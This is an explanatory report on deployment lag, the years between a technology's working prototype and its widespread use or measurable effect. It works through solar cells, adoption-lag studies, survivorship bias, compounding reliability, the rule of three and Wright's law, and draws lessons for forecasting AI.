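# Deployment lag: the time between a working prototype and real-world impact, in engineering and in AI

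## What deployment lag is and where it is measured from

Deployment lag is the time from a technology's first working version until many people use it and it changes something measurable. Historians and economists have measured this lag for cars, televisions and power stations, and it is often decades long. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) now need similar measurements, because a system can pass a test long before it changes anything outside the laboratory. The length of the lag depends heavily on which events mark its start and end, so two people who agree on every date in a technology's history can still report lags that differ by fifty years.

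### Five moments and four gaps

A technology that succeeds passes through five moments that a historian could try to date:

1. It becomes possible to build, because the science, materials and parts all exist.
2. A working prototype runs. This is a device or system that does its task at least once, under conditions its makers chose.
3. A product goes on sale.
4. Use becomes widespread.
5. An effect shows in figures for output, health or safety.

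*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) credits the economist Joseph Schumpeter with the old division of technological progress into invention, innovation and diffusion. Three of the gaps between a technology becoming possible and having a measurable effect can be named after these stages. Invention is making the first working version, so the *invention gap* runs from possibility to prototype. Innovation is turning the prototype into a product people can use, and the *innovation gap* runs from prototype to sale. Diffusion is the product's spread among users, and the *diffusion gap* runs from sale to widespread use. The gap between widespread use and a measurable effect has no settled name, so this report calls it the *payoff gap*. Deployment lag in the full sense runs from prototype to measurable effect. Many published figures cover only part of that period, and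 some also include part of the invention gap.

Real technologies don't follow the list neatly. Research continues long after a product goes on sale, and an effect can show in one niche while use elsewhere is still rare. Much of the delay may also have little to do with the device. The motor car, for example, needed roads, filling stations and repair shops. These are complementary investments, the other changes needed before a technology can have much real-world impact.

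Some of the moments are also much easier to date than others. A product launch usually leaves a record, but "widespread" use has no date until someone picks a threshold. In 2018, Gross, Hanna and colleagues looked for an agreed threshold in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* and found none. The definitions in their literature survey included 10% of a technology's eventual saturation level and a market share anywhere from 5% to 50%. The energy historian Vaclav Smil uses a threshold of 25% of the world's energy supply for a new fuel.

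Gross and colleagues date a technology's "widespread use" from the first year it reaches 20% of its own peak, measured by the number in use for a consumer product and by installed capacity for a power source. They concede that 15% or 50% would also have been defensible. A drawback of their rule is that the date moves later while a technology is still growing, because the latest figure has to stand in for the peak.

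Start dates also vary, even within a single study. Gross and colleagues measure wind power from a 200-kilowatt turbine that the Danish engineer Johannes Juul completed in 1957, but they measure nuclear power from a 1941 committee report proposing uranium as a source of power, which is a proposal rather than a prototype. They chose only technologies that had succeeded, largely because those had good data. This risks survivorship bias, the error of studying only successes and treating them as typical. A prototype that never reaches the market has an innovation gap with no end, so the average excludes it.

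### Adoption, intensity of use and the S-curve

Adoption is the decision of one person, firm or country to start using a technology. Intensity of use is how much the adopters then use it. A firm that opens a new program once a month and a firm that runs its whole business on it both count as adopters, so adoption can be high while very little changes.

Fink and colleagues describe a way to express differences in intensity of use as years, by counting how long ago the United States was at a country's current level. Vietnam in 1994 had about as many personal computers per head as the United States had in 1980, which puts it 14 years behind. Economists have estimated a different measure, *adoption lag*, for dozens of technologies. It is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. Because it measures only arrival, a country can have a short adoption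 lag and still use the technology lightly for decades.

The share of potential users who have adopted a technology usually follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then fast, then levelling off near saturation. Zvi Griliches's classic 1957 example was the spread of hybrid corn seed across the American Midwest. Some explanations assume that people learn about the technology from those who already use it, so adoption spreads much like an infection. Others start from differences among users, since a new machine pays for itself sooner in some firms than in others.

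The S-shape of the adoption curve explains some of the disagreement over lags. A lag measured to 10% of saturation covers mostly the slow early stretch, while one measured to 50% also includes much of the steep part. The curve also describes the number of adopters more than how much they use the technology. Fink and colleagues cite earlier work by the economist Diego Comin and others, who found that the S-shape fits poorly once the measure includes intensity of use.

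### Brooks's four time scales

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, offers a practitioner's version of these distinctions. In a blog post of 1 August, *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks (2026) argues that people jump between time scales and so make badly wrong predictions.

By his account, research takes ten to twenty years to get from a new idea to a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes far longer. After that, improvements may arrive every six months or so, which makes everything seem to move at that speed. His main example is the neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI. He traces it from a mathematical model of neurons in 1943, through a 1960 version that resembles the modern one, to the image-recognition results of 2012 and large language models about a decade later.

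Hype grows much faster than deployment. Brooks saw no advertisements for "AI agents" on San Francisco's buses in mid-2025, but a year later he had trouble finding a bus with AI advertising about anything else. Hype reflects attention, so it isn't one of the five moments above, but an observer can mistake its speed for the speed of the technology.

Brooks measures deployment at scale from a solidly engineered product to mass adoption. He estimates that this takes 20 years or more for software, even though an extra copy of a program costs almost nothing, because businesses are slow to rebuild their practices around it. He expects hardware to take longer. He says that reshaping the economy takes more than 50 years of continuous use at scale, and his examples include household electrification, commercial air travel and container shipping.

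The figures of 20 and 50 years are Brooks's own estimates. He supports them with cases he picked, and he gives no rule for when the clock starts or stops. For example, he says every computer science graduate student had heard of Linux, the free operating system, within five years of its 1991 release, and he gives 2012 as the year Microsoft adopted it. That makes 21 years, but only if adoption by one large competitor is the right end point. He also seems to be influenced by personal experience. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, he recalls a research result of his own that took thirty years to start becoming practical. The post is persuasive as a warning against confusing the scales, but the numbers are better read as an experienced engineer's rules of thumb.

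He also assigns no length to the work between a demonstration, where research ends, and a well-engineered product, where deployment begins. For some technologies, this innovation gap takes up much of the total time.

### The solar cell, measured several ways

In 1876 William Grylls Adams and Richard Evans Day discovered that selenium produces electricity when exposed to light, an example of the photovoltaic effect. The US Department of Energy's *solar timeline* also lists an earlier possible start date, 1839, when Edmond Becquerel saw the effect with metal electrodes in a solution. Charles Fritts built selenium cells in 1883 and hoped they might compete with Edison's coal-fired power plants. The cells converted less than 1% of sunlight into electricity, according to *April 25, 1954* (2009), a short history by the American Physical Society (APS).

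Whether Fritts's cell was a working prototype depends on the task. If the task is to get some current out of light, it was. If the task is to run useful equipment, the prototype came 71 years later, on 25 April 1954, when Bell Laboratories in New Jersey demonstrated a silicon cell of about 6% efficiency by powering a toy Ferris wheel and a radio transmitter. The date when the invention became possible also depends on which discovery is counted. In 1940 Russell Ohl, a Bell researcher, noticed current flowing through a cracked piece of silicon when light fell on it, and the crack turned out to mark the kind of junction on which silicon cells depend. The invention gap before the 1954 cell is 78 years if counted from the 1876 work on selenium and 14 years if counted from Ohl's observation.

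The date of first sale depends even more on what is counted as a sale. Western Electric began to sell licences for silicon solar cells in 1955, and early products included solar-powered dollar-bill changers. In 1958 a small solar array powered the radios of the satellite Vanguard I, and solar cells soon became the standard power source in space. By 1983 world sales of photovoltaic equipment exceeded $250 million a year, and a 6-megawatt plant in California was feeding the public grid.

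Gross and colleagues chose 1991 because they wanted the date when grid-connected solar power entered the market in one leading country. That year Germany began its 1,000 roofs programme, which paid 70% of the cost of putting panels on private homes. By 1995 the programme had produced about 2,100 installations totalling 5.3 megawatts, less than the capacity of the single Californian plant of 1983. So the innovation gap for solar cells was one year or 37 years, depending on whether the product is a bill changer's power supply or grid-connected panels on a home.

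Gross and colleagues dated widespread use to the year capacity passed a fifth of its peak, and they took German capacity in 2015, 39.3 gigawatts, as the peak. Germany passed a fifth of that, 7.9 gigawatts, in 2009, 55 years after the Bell cell. *Growth in renewable energy in 2025* (2026), from the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, puts German solar capacity at 117 gigawatts at the end of 2025. A fifth of that is 23.4 gigawatts, more than twice what Germany had in 2009, so the same rule now gives a later year. The official target for 2030 is 215 gigawatts, a fifth of which is more than the entire 2015 total. If Germany reaches it, the rule will date widespread use to more than 60 years after the Bell cell. The two data series may not count exactly the same installations, but the discrepancy is unlikely to be large enough to move the date back to 2009.

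Measuring deployment by share of the whole market gives different dates again. Solar power supplied just over 10% of the world's electricity in the first half of 2026, up from 5.6% in the first half of 2023, according to figures from the think tank Ember reported in pv magazine's *Battery boom brings round-the-clock solar closer, Ember says* (2026). Solar was therefore widespread by 2023 if the threshold is 5% of the electricity market, but it is still far from Smil's threshold of 25% of all energy, since electricity is only part of the energy supply.

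Solar power is also at an earlier stage of deployment after dark than during the day. *Battery storage unlocks the era of ‘anytime solar’* (Energy-Storage.news, 2026) reports, using Ember's data, that solar contributed almost nothing to Chile's evening supply in early 2023, but that by the first half of 2026 batteries were meeting over 10% of evening demand.

Finally, what counts as the effect depends on what one hoped solar cells would change. If the aim was to power satellites, the effect came within four years of the Bell demonstration. If the aim was to stop the growth of fossil-fuel power, the best candidate so far is 2025. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) reports that low-carbon generation rose by 887 terawatt-hours that year while demand rose by 849, and that solar power alone covered three-quarters of the new demand. Fossil generation fell by 0.2%. It had fallen in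 a few earlier years, but Lempriere (2026), in *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for ‘first time ever’*, reports that Ember considers this the first fall caused by a structural shift to clean power rather than by an economic crisis or other one-off event. A drop that small could reverse in a year of weak wind or strong demand. Solar power had also presumably held fossil generation below what it would otherwise have been for years before 2025, when the effect became visible in the world total.

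Years between possible start and end points for the solar cell:

| Start | First products on sale, 1955 | German roof programme, 1991 | Widespread in Germany by the 2015 peak, 2009 | Fossil generation falls, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect in selenium, 1876 | 79 | 115 | 133 | 149 |
| Bell silicon cell, 1954 | 1 | 37 | 55 | 71 |
| German roof programme, 1991 | – | – | 18 | 34 |

Every number in the table is a defensible "lag" for the same technology.

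### Two dates for AI

Forecasts about AI have the same ambiguity, because "when AI can do X" and "when AI does most of X" are different dates. Suppose a model completes a set of difficult tax returns correctly in a test. This establishes its capability, which is what it can do at its best, but not its reliability, which is how often it gets returns right in ordinary use. The date of the test is also different from the dates when a firm sells the service, when most taxpayers use it, and when the cost of preparing taxes falls. Two forecasters asked when AI will "automate tax preparation" could therefore give answers twenty years apart simply because they have different milestones in mind. For self-driving cars, such dates have already turned out to be far apart.

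The ambiguity also affects forecasts that use historical lags. Past cases belong in one reference class, the set from which a forecaster takes a base rate, only if their lags start and end at equivalent stages. Brooks's 20-year lag for software starts at a solidly engineered product, so adding it to the date of a test result leaves out the time needed to turn the tested system into that product. Conversely, if a lag is measured from the first prototype, adding it to the date a system went on sale counts the innovation gap twice.

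## How long past technologies took

Researchers quote averages of 17 to 47 years for past technologies, but most of these figures cover different parts of a technology's life, so they are not directly comparable. The closest match to deployment lag is a median of 32 years for 13 energy technologies and consumer products. That period ends at widespread use, so it leaves out the payoff gap.

### From the laboratory to widespread use

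The 32-year figure comes from Gross and colleagues. Most of their timelines run from the first laboratory test to 20% of peak use, usually in one country that adopted early. They also recorded when products first went on sale, and the phases before and after that point each have a median of 18 years. (The medians of the parts don't have to add up to the median of the whole.) So for a typical technology in the sample, about half of the lag passed before anyone could buy it.

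| Technology and market | Invention | First sale | Widespread use | Years before sale | Years after sale | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, US | 1885 | 1908 | 1954 | 23 | 46 | 69 |
| Solar power, Germany | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 | 37 | 18 | 55 |
| Combined-cycle gas turbine, UK | 1949 | 1990 | 1995 | 41 | 5 | 46 |
| Cathode-ray television, US | 1912 | 1938 | 1956 | 26 | 18 | 44 |
| Wind power, Denmark | 1957 | 1979 | 1997 | 22 | 18 | 40 |
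| Nuclear power, France | 1941 | 1959 | 1980 | 18 | 21 | 39 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, UK | 1976 | 1981 | 2008 | 5 | 27 | 32 |
| Mobile phone, US | 1970 | 1983 | 1999 | 13 | 16 | 29 |
| Lithium-ion battery, world | 1979 | 1991 | 2006 | 12 | 15 | 27 |
| Video recorder, UK | 1956 | 1975 | 1983 | 19 | 8 | 27 |
| LED light, UK | 1992 | 2002 | not by 2016 | 10 | 14+ | 24+ |
| Cash card, UK | 1964 | 1971 | 1986 | 7 | 15 | 22 |
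| LCD television, world | 1988 | 1993 | 2008 | 5 | 15 | 20 |

The gas turbine is an odd case because European rules restricted the use of gas for electricity from 1975 to 1990. Gross and colleagues include those 15 years in the market phase when they calculate their medians, but the dates in the table put those years before the first sale.

The car's 69 years surprised Gross and colleagues, who knew how quickly Americans had taken to it. Their rule explains much of the result, because it required the fleet to pass a fifth of its 2014 size. The United States reached that point in 1954, with 53 million household vehicles. Cars were already widespread by any ordinary standard, but the fleet kept growing with population and incomes, to 258 million in 2014. The split between the phases is also debatable. Gross and colleagues start the market phase with Ford's Model T in 1908, but a history of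 the industry that they cite dates the start of American car-making as a business to 1900.

The type of technology seems to matter. The four ways of generating electricity took a median of 43 years, and the other nine technologies took 27. Among those nine, products that replaced something familiar took a median of 27 years and products that created a new market took 35.5. Each group has only four or five cases, so replacing one technology with another could change these medians a lot. Two of the four "new market" products, the cash card and the video recorder, were among the quicker ones.

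Studies of groups of technologies find longer times than studies of single technologies. Gross and colleagues cite Wilson and Grubler, who examined clusters of interdependent energy technologies and concluded that a cluster takes 80 to 130 years to dominate the world market.

### Arrival around the world

Economists have much more data on adoption lag, which ends when a technology arrives in a country, than on deployment lag. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated an average adoption lag of 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries.

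Few countries kept a record of their first steamship or telephone, so Comin and Hobijn infer the arrival date from the shape of later usage figures. They work with the logarithm of use, which turns steady percentage growth into a straight line. Their model treats a technology as a series of versions, each adding less than the one before. Use therefore climbs steeply just after the technology arrives, and the curve then bends towards a steady trend. The more sharply a country's curve is still bending, the more recently the technology probably arrived there.

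The researchers next estimate the curve's bend from American data, which they trust most, and fit the same bend to other countries. Sliding the curve left or right changes the arrival date, while sliding it up or down changes how intensively the country uses the technology, which the model treats separately.

An earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008), uses steam and motor ships as an example and dates their invention to an American steamboat patent of 1788. The American curve is already fairly flat in the early data, and the fitted model gives an arrival date of 1813, a lag of 25 years. The curves for Argentina, Japan and Nigeria are successively steeper and give arrival dates of 1868, 1901 and 1959, which makes Nigeria's lag 171 years. The model fits Japan badly because it cannot represent the near-total destruction of the Japanese merchant fleet in the Second World War.

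These estimates depend on the assumption that the bend in the adoption curve has the same shape in every country. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, tested this by letting the shape vary between countries. In 94% of cases they could not reject a common shape, and the new lags correlated closely with the old ones. These results are reassuring only for the cases that pass an earlier filter. Researchers discard estimates that have large errors or that imply a country adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention. After this step, Fink and colleagues kept 57% of their country–technology pairs, including 23 of 110 countries for second-generation (2G) mobile networks.

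The averages from this line of work agree closely:

- The 2008 draft has a mean of 47 years and a median of 35, compared with a mean of 45 in the published version.
- Comin and Mestieri found a mean of 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries.
- Fink and colleagues, writing for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, found a mean of 41 and a median of 36 for 31 technologies in 139 countries.

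This is much weaker confirmation than three independent studies would provide, because all three teams use the same database and nearly the same method. Estimates for individual technologies also vary more between studies than the averages do. Comin and Mestieri estimate an average lag of 130 years for cotton-spinning spindles and 110 for ships, while Fink and colleagues estimate 117 and 119. At the other end of the range, Fink and colleagues estimate a lag of two years for fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks.

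A mean adoption lag of about 40 years is also a poor guide to the lag in the country where a technology begins, because it averages over dozens of countries, many of them poor. Dates for a technology's arrival and its widespread use can also be far apart, as they are for the car. Fink and colleagues estimate that cars reached the average country in 1924, 39 years after 1885. By the rule of Gross and colleagues, the car did not become widespread even in the United States until 30 years after that.

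### Sales take-offs and medicine's 17 years

Marketing researchers measure the lag to another point, when a new product's sales begin to surge. In *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations* (2002), Rajshree Agarwal and Barry Bayus studied this "takeoff" for 30 consumer and industrial products sold in the United States over 150 years. They argue that sales take off because new firms improve on the primitive first versions, rather than because prices fall, which is the usual explanation. The number of competing firms rose before sales did in every market they examined, from sewing machines to antibiotics, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Causes Markets To Take Off?*

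Bayus, Kang and Agarwal (2007) describe two slow periods in a row, an "incubation" between invention and commercialisation and then an introductory period of low sales with few competitors. If they are right, the date of first sale is a poor guide to when rapid growth starts, and a forecaster who allows only for incubation will expect growth too early.

The usual figure for the delay between medical research and practice is 17 years. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers that quantified delays in health research, but could compare few of them because the papers measured different things between different points. *How long does biomedical research take?* (2015) lists three separate estimates of 17 years, but these cover different, overlapping parts of the process, so their agreement is closer to coincidence than to confirmation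 of the figure.

The larger problem with using the 17-year figure is its start date. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* (2020) traces the figure to studies that measured the time from the beginning of research to some aspect of adoption in clinics. The 17 years therefore include time before any treatment existed, and may end before most patients benefit. Adding 17 years to the date of a successful trial would count the research twice.

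Fink and colleagues measure adoption lags for medical procedures from a later point, the invention itself. They estimate lags of 14 years for kidney transplants, 19 for liver transplants and 13 for heart surgery, each based on data from at most 24 countries.

### The wait before the prototype

Some of these measurements include part of the invention gap, which comes before any prototype exists. Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter *Construction Physics*, has tried to measure that gap separately. In 2026 he used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to estimate how much earlier each of 166 inventions could have been made.

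Most past technologies could not have been invented much earlier than they were, according to Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), a post on an economics blog. The aeroplane is a typical case. Powered flight needed an engine with a high power-to-weight ratio, and such engines appeared around 1880. The earliest feasible date was therefore the late 1880s, about 15 years before the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

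Potter's result concerns the years before the prototype, so it doesn't change any estimate of deployment lag. But if inventors usually act soon after the parts become available, the decades of delay in the other studies probably come mostly from turning prototypes into products and getting people to use them.

The reliability of the result depends on the feasibility dates, which are judgements made with hindsight. As with the solar cell, each date depends on which discovery counts as the enabling one, and an AI model has to choose that discovery for every invention on the list. Any list of inventions also leaves out things that people could have built long ago and still haven't.

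### Have lags become shorter?

WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) reports a "striking acceleration" in global adoption. It mainly contrasts the telegraph and the car, which took around four decades to reach countries around the world, with ChatGPT, which had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022. The statistical support comes from Fink and colleagues, who say in their abstract that adoption lags fell from 50 years for pre-1950 technologies to 15 years for post-2000 ones.

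The second figure, the abstract's 15 years, doesn't match the paper's results. Only two technologies in the data date from after 2000, third-generation (3G) and 4G mobile networks, and their average lags are 7 and 2 years. The 13 technologies from 1950 onwards average about 17 years, so the 15-year figure may come from a similar group.

The lag has still clearly declined over time. The unweighted average is 67 years for the 12 technologies from before 1900, 40 years for the six from 1900 to 1949, 21 years for the ten from 1950 to 1989, and 6 years for the three since then. Comin and Hobijn had already reported in their draft that the average lag was 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented ten years later. The rate of decline was almost the same before and after 1950, so the trend began long before digital technology. They add that it can't continue forever. Later estimates put the lag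 for the internet, dated to 1983, at about six years, and at that rate of decline the lag would reach zero for inventions of the late 1990s.

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

The most recent part of the fall is the least trustworthy. Fink and colleagues start the clock at different stages for different technologies:

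| Technology | Event taken as the invention | Mean lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | Silicon cell at Bell Laboratories, 1954 | 56 |
| Electric car | General Motors prototype, 1973 | 37 |
| Wind power | First reliable multi-megawatt turbine, Denmark, 1978 | 23 |
| 2G network | Launch in Finland, 1991 | 8 |
| 3G network | Public launch in Japan, 2001 | 7 |
| 4G network | Commercial launch in Norway, 2009 | 2 |

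The lags for the energy technologies and the electric car start from a device, while those for the three phone networks start from a commercial launch and so leave out the whole innovation gap. That gap can be large, since Gross and colleagues found 13 years between the first mobile phone and the first sale. Fink and colleagues list mobile phones in general separately, dated to 1973, with a mean lag of 14 years.

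The end point is also easier to reach for the networks. Fink and colleagues measure them by how many people live within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. A 4G network is also an upgrade that an existing phone company sells to existing customers. Yet these three generations of one technology are the only evidence for the paper's most dramatic result, that lags shrink by 5.7% for each later year of invention after 1990, compared with 0.9% before.

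WIPO's comparison with ChatGPT has the same fault, because it starts at a product's release and ends at the first users. ChatGPT did arrive faster than the telegraph, which needed wires in every country, while ChatGPT could use the existing internet, as WIPO points out. But the comparison leaves out the years of work on language models before November 2022, and having some users in a country does not mean that use is widespread.

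These data make lags seem to shrink faster than they did, because they include slow adopters of old technologies but leave out many slow adopters of recent ones. The 2008 draft uses figures up to 2003 and requires more than ten yearly observations for each country, so a country that first took up the internet in 1998 can't appear. The longest lag the method could find for the internet is about ten years. For mobile phones and personal computers, both dated to 1973, the limit is about 20 years. In the results of Fink and colleagues, 99% of the estimates for each of those two technologies are 19 years or less.

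Records that start late can have the opposite effect, making a lag look too long. The data on electric cars begin in 2010, 37 years after the chosen prototype, and the mean lag is exactly 37 years, with hardly any variation between countries. For tractors, the median, 90th percentile and 99th percentile lags are all 69 years, which corresponds to 1961, when the United Nations' farm statistics begin. The fertiliser dates also cluster at 1961. All these dates seem to reflect when record-keeping began.

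Rich countries offer a cleaner test because they adopt early, so the cut-off excludes fewer of them. Fink and colleagues' trend lines imply a typical lag in advanced economies of about 39 years for a technology from 1820 and about 14 years for one from 1973. In developing economies, the implied lag falls from 94 years to 14. Lags have probably shortened in both groups, but much of the fall in the world average comes from poorer countries catching up. Forecasters can learn little from that part of the trend about how soon a new technology will spread in the country that invents it.

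Gross and colleagues offer weaker evidence on early markets. In their sample, the seven technologies from before 1960 took a median of 44 years to go from invention to widespread use, and the six later ones took a median of about 25. However, the older group includes all four power technologies, which are slow as a group, and Gross and colleagues say a larger sample would be needed to confirm a trend.

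Some recent technologies are still slow to deploy. WIPO reports that genetically modified crops take an average of 16.5 years to get from discovery to regulatory approval, before farmers can plant them commercially. Direct reduced iron, which is made without a blast furnace, took six decades to reach 1% of its market.

### The technologies that are missing

Survivorship bias affects nearly all of these figures, not only those of Gross and colleagues. All 30 products that Agarwal and Bayus studied led to successful new markets. Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. Comin and Mestieri selected 25 technologies from a database of 104, partly for their broad coverage, and then assumed that the 25 were representative of everything invented in the period, which is hard to accept.

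Suppose ten prototypes appear in the same year, four are in wide use 30 years later, and the other six never spread. A historian who studies only the four will correctly report that successful technologies took 30 years. But when all ten were new, the chance that any given one would be in wide use 30 years later was only 40%. The studies above include only technologies that succeeded, so they can't be used to calculate that percentage. The share of promising discoveries that fail has to come from other research.

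Leaving out technologies that are still being adopted causes a subtler form of the same bias. LED lights made up 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes in 2016, 24 years after their invention. Gross and colleagues included them anyway and marked them as unfinished. If they had included only completed cases, they would have dropped a slow recent technology and kept the LCD television, a fast one. Any sample of completed cases is biased toward fast technologies, and the bias is strongest among the newest, since only the fast ones have had time to finish.

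The selection may also exclude some fast successes. The international databases over-represent technologies that governments have counted for decades, such as railways, steel, electricity and cars, and many of these need expensive equipment or networks. A cheap product that spread in five years would be missing if no statistical office tracked it.

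## Why a working prototype is not yet a usable product

Gross and colleagues found that the median technology in their sample took 18 years to get from its first laboratory test to its first sale. A prototype may have worked only a few times, with its makers present and with little regard for cost, so they still have to make it work thousands of times without them, at a price customers will pay.

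### Best cases and ordinary cases

The makers of a prototype choose the task, the setting and often which attempt the audience sees, so a demonstration shows something close to the device's best performance. Customers also see its average and worst performance. Brooks advises laughing at claims that a laboratory demo will change the world in two years when it barely works and has PhD students looking after it behind the scenes.

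One of Brooks's own results, a way for a robot to map its surroundings, took thirty years to reach practical use. A moving robot's estimate of its position drifts, but when the robot recognises a place it has already visited, it can correct both that estimate and its map. Brooks presented this idea at a conference in 1985, where two researchers from Toulouse independently presented it too. Brooks had run no experiments, and by his account both teams' geometry was bad. Another pair of researchers improved the mathematics in 1986, and hundreds of people then spent about 20 years trying to make the method practical. Mapping with cameras, which Brooks had proposed, worked at large scale only once graphics chips became cheap, and demand from AI drove their production.

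The electric light bulb was stuck at a similar stage for most of the nineteenth century. Humphry Davy made a strip of platinum glow with a battery in 1802, and later inventors built lamps on the same principle. These lamps were too expensive, often because of their platinum filaments, or burned out too quickly, according to *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”*, an essay on the blog The Roots of Progress. Edison's carbon filament of October 1879 lasted about 14 hours, and the bamboo filaments his laboratory adopted the next year could last up to 1,200. For a household that used a lamp four hours a night, this could mean replacing the bulb every ten months instead of twice a week. Edison also gave his filaments a high electrical resistance, so the lamps drew less current and their supply wires needed less copper.

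The essay also argues that the earlier lamps were only prototypes, and that inventing something means making a practical version of it. This is a reasonable definition of "invent", but it makes lags look shorter, because measuring from the first practical version leaves out most of the innovation gap.

The length of the ballpoint pen's innovation gap depends heavily on which prototype is taken as the starting point. John Loud patented a pen with a rolling ball in the United States in 1888. It could mark leather and other rough surfaces, but it was no good for writing letters. A ballpoint needs ink that is thin enough to flow around the ball but thick enough not to leak, and a ball that fits its socket very closely. László Bíró, a Hungarian newspaper editor, patented a version in 1938 that used a thick, quick-drying ink he had developed with his brother György. Ballpoints went on sale in the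 1940s, and many of the early ones still leaked. The gap is more than 50 years if measured from Loud's patent and less than ten if measured from Bíró's.

### Small error rates in long tasks

A prototype that gets almost every step right can still fail at most of the tasks people give it, because errors compound. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, and one mistake spoils the whole task. The chance of completing the task is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the chance rises to about 90%.

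| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The first and second rows would look almost the same in a ten-step demonstration, but a customer with a 100-step task would notice the difference at once. The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent on a long job.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. If a supervisor corrects nine out of ten mistakes, a device with 99% reliability performs like one with 99.9%. This is one reason early products often come with an operator, so a buyer who expected to save on labour may save much less.

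The chance of failure grows with the number of parts, as it does with the number of steps. ENIAC, the electronic computer completed in 1945, used more than 17,000 vacuum tubes. If each tube had lasted 10,000 hours on average, which would have been fine in a radio, a tube somewhere in the machine would have failed about every 35 minutes. The engineers worried about reliability, but some later said it was less of a problem than they had feared, particularly if they left the tubes running to avoid the stress of heating and cooling.

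Engineers count reliability in "nines", so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. As a rule of thumb, each further nine takes about as much work as the one before, even though the gain looks ten times smaller. Going from 90% to 99% removes nine-tenths of the failures, and so does going from 99% to 99.9%. Failures usually have a few common causes and many rare ones. Engineers fix the common ones first, so for each further nine they have to find a new set of rarer causes, and fixing each one improves reliability less.

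The rule is only rough. One good design change can eliminate a whole class of failures. But a later nine of reliability may take more work than an earlier one, because the team has to run the device about ten times as long to see the same number of failures.

### Failures too rare to see in testing

Even a perfect test record says little about rare failures. Suppose a device fails with probability *p* on each use, independently of other uses. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

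(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is therefore about 3/*n*, which is known as the *rule of three*.

If a team tests a new hospital pump 300 times without a fault, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/300, or 1%, so the test can't rule out one failure in every hundred uses. A hospital that used the pump 50 times a day could see a failure every two days.

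If the hospital wants evidence that the pump fails less than once in a million uses, the team needs 3 million trials without a failure. At 50 a day, that would take one pump 164 years. A thousand pumps could do it in 60 days, but a developer at the prototype stage has only a few. The rarest failures therefore tend to appear after a product is in use, so cautious customers wait for others to go first.

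The rule can also make a device look more reliable than it is, because it assumes that the trials resemble ordinary use, which they don't if the makers choose easy conditions. A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. If the team then changes the design to fix the fault, the earlier trials tested a different device, so strictly speaking the count of trials starts again.

### Making many, at a cost buyers accept

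A laboratory can build one working device by discarding the ones that fail, but a factory has to pay for its failures. Yield is the share of units that come out good, and losses compound across the stages of a process. If each of 100 stages spoils 1% of the units, the yield is 37%, and each good unit costs 2.7 times as much as it would if nothing went wrong. Penicillin is a well-known example of a product that worked before anyone could make enough of it.

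Costs usually fall as a factory gains experience. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, described a regular pattern in the cost of aircraft, and researchers have since found similar patterns in many other products. *Wright's law* is

cost = *a* · *x*^(−*b*)

Here *x* is the total number of units made so far, *a* is the cost of the first unit and *b* sets how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). A "20% learning rate" means each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, so 2^(−*b*) = 0.8 and *b* ≈ 0.32.

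Suppose the first unit costs $1,000 and the learning rate is 20%. The second unit costs $800, the fourth $640 and the eighth $512. The 1,024th, after ten doublings, costs $107, and the millionth costs about $12.

The law relates cost to total output, the number of units made to date, so predicting when cost will fall also requires a production plan. At a 20% learning rate, total output must grow to 8.6 times its starting level to halve the cost. A firm that doubles its total output every year halves its cost in just over three years. A firm that makes the same number of units every year needs far longer, because each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

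A new product can get stuck because its price will fall if people buy it, but few people will buy it until the price falls. The International Energy Agency's commentary *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026) describes start-ups in this position, competing with established products that have decades of refinement and large-scale production behind them. Lithium-ion batteries overcame this problem partly because governments that wanted electric vehicles created a dependable market. The batteries kept becoming safer, faster to charge and more energy-dense long after they first went on sale.

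Wright's law is a pattern in past data, and its cause is open to dispute. Cumulative production and research both grow over time, so it is hard to tell which lowered the cost. Causation also runs partly the other way, because a product that becomes cheaper for any reason will sell more. Subsidizing production may therefore lower costs by less than the full 20% per doubling.

### Trials and certification

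Some tests take a fixed time, however much money the developer has. If a medical implant has to last ten years, a full test takes ten years. Engineers can shorten this by wearing the implant out artificially, but they then have to argue that the result carries over to normal use. Trials for rare side effects need many patients. To be 95% confident that a serious side effect occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients, researchers need about 30,000 patients without a single case (the "rule of three").

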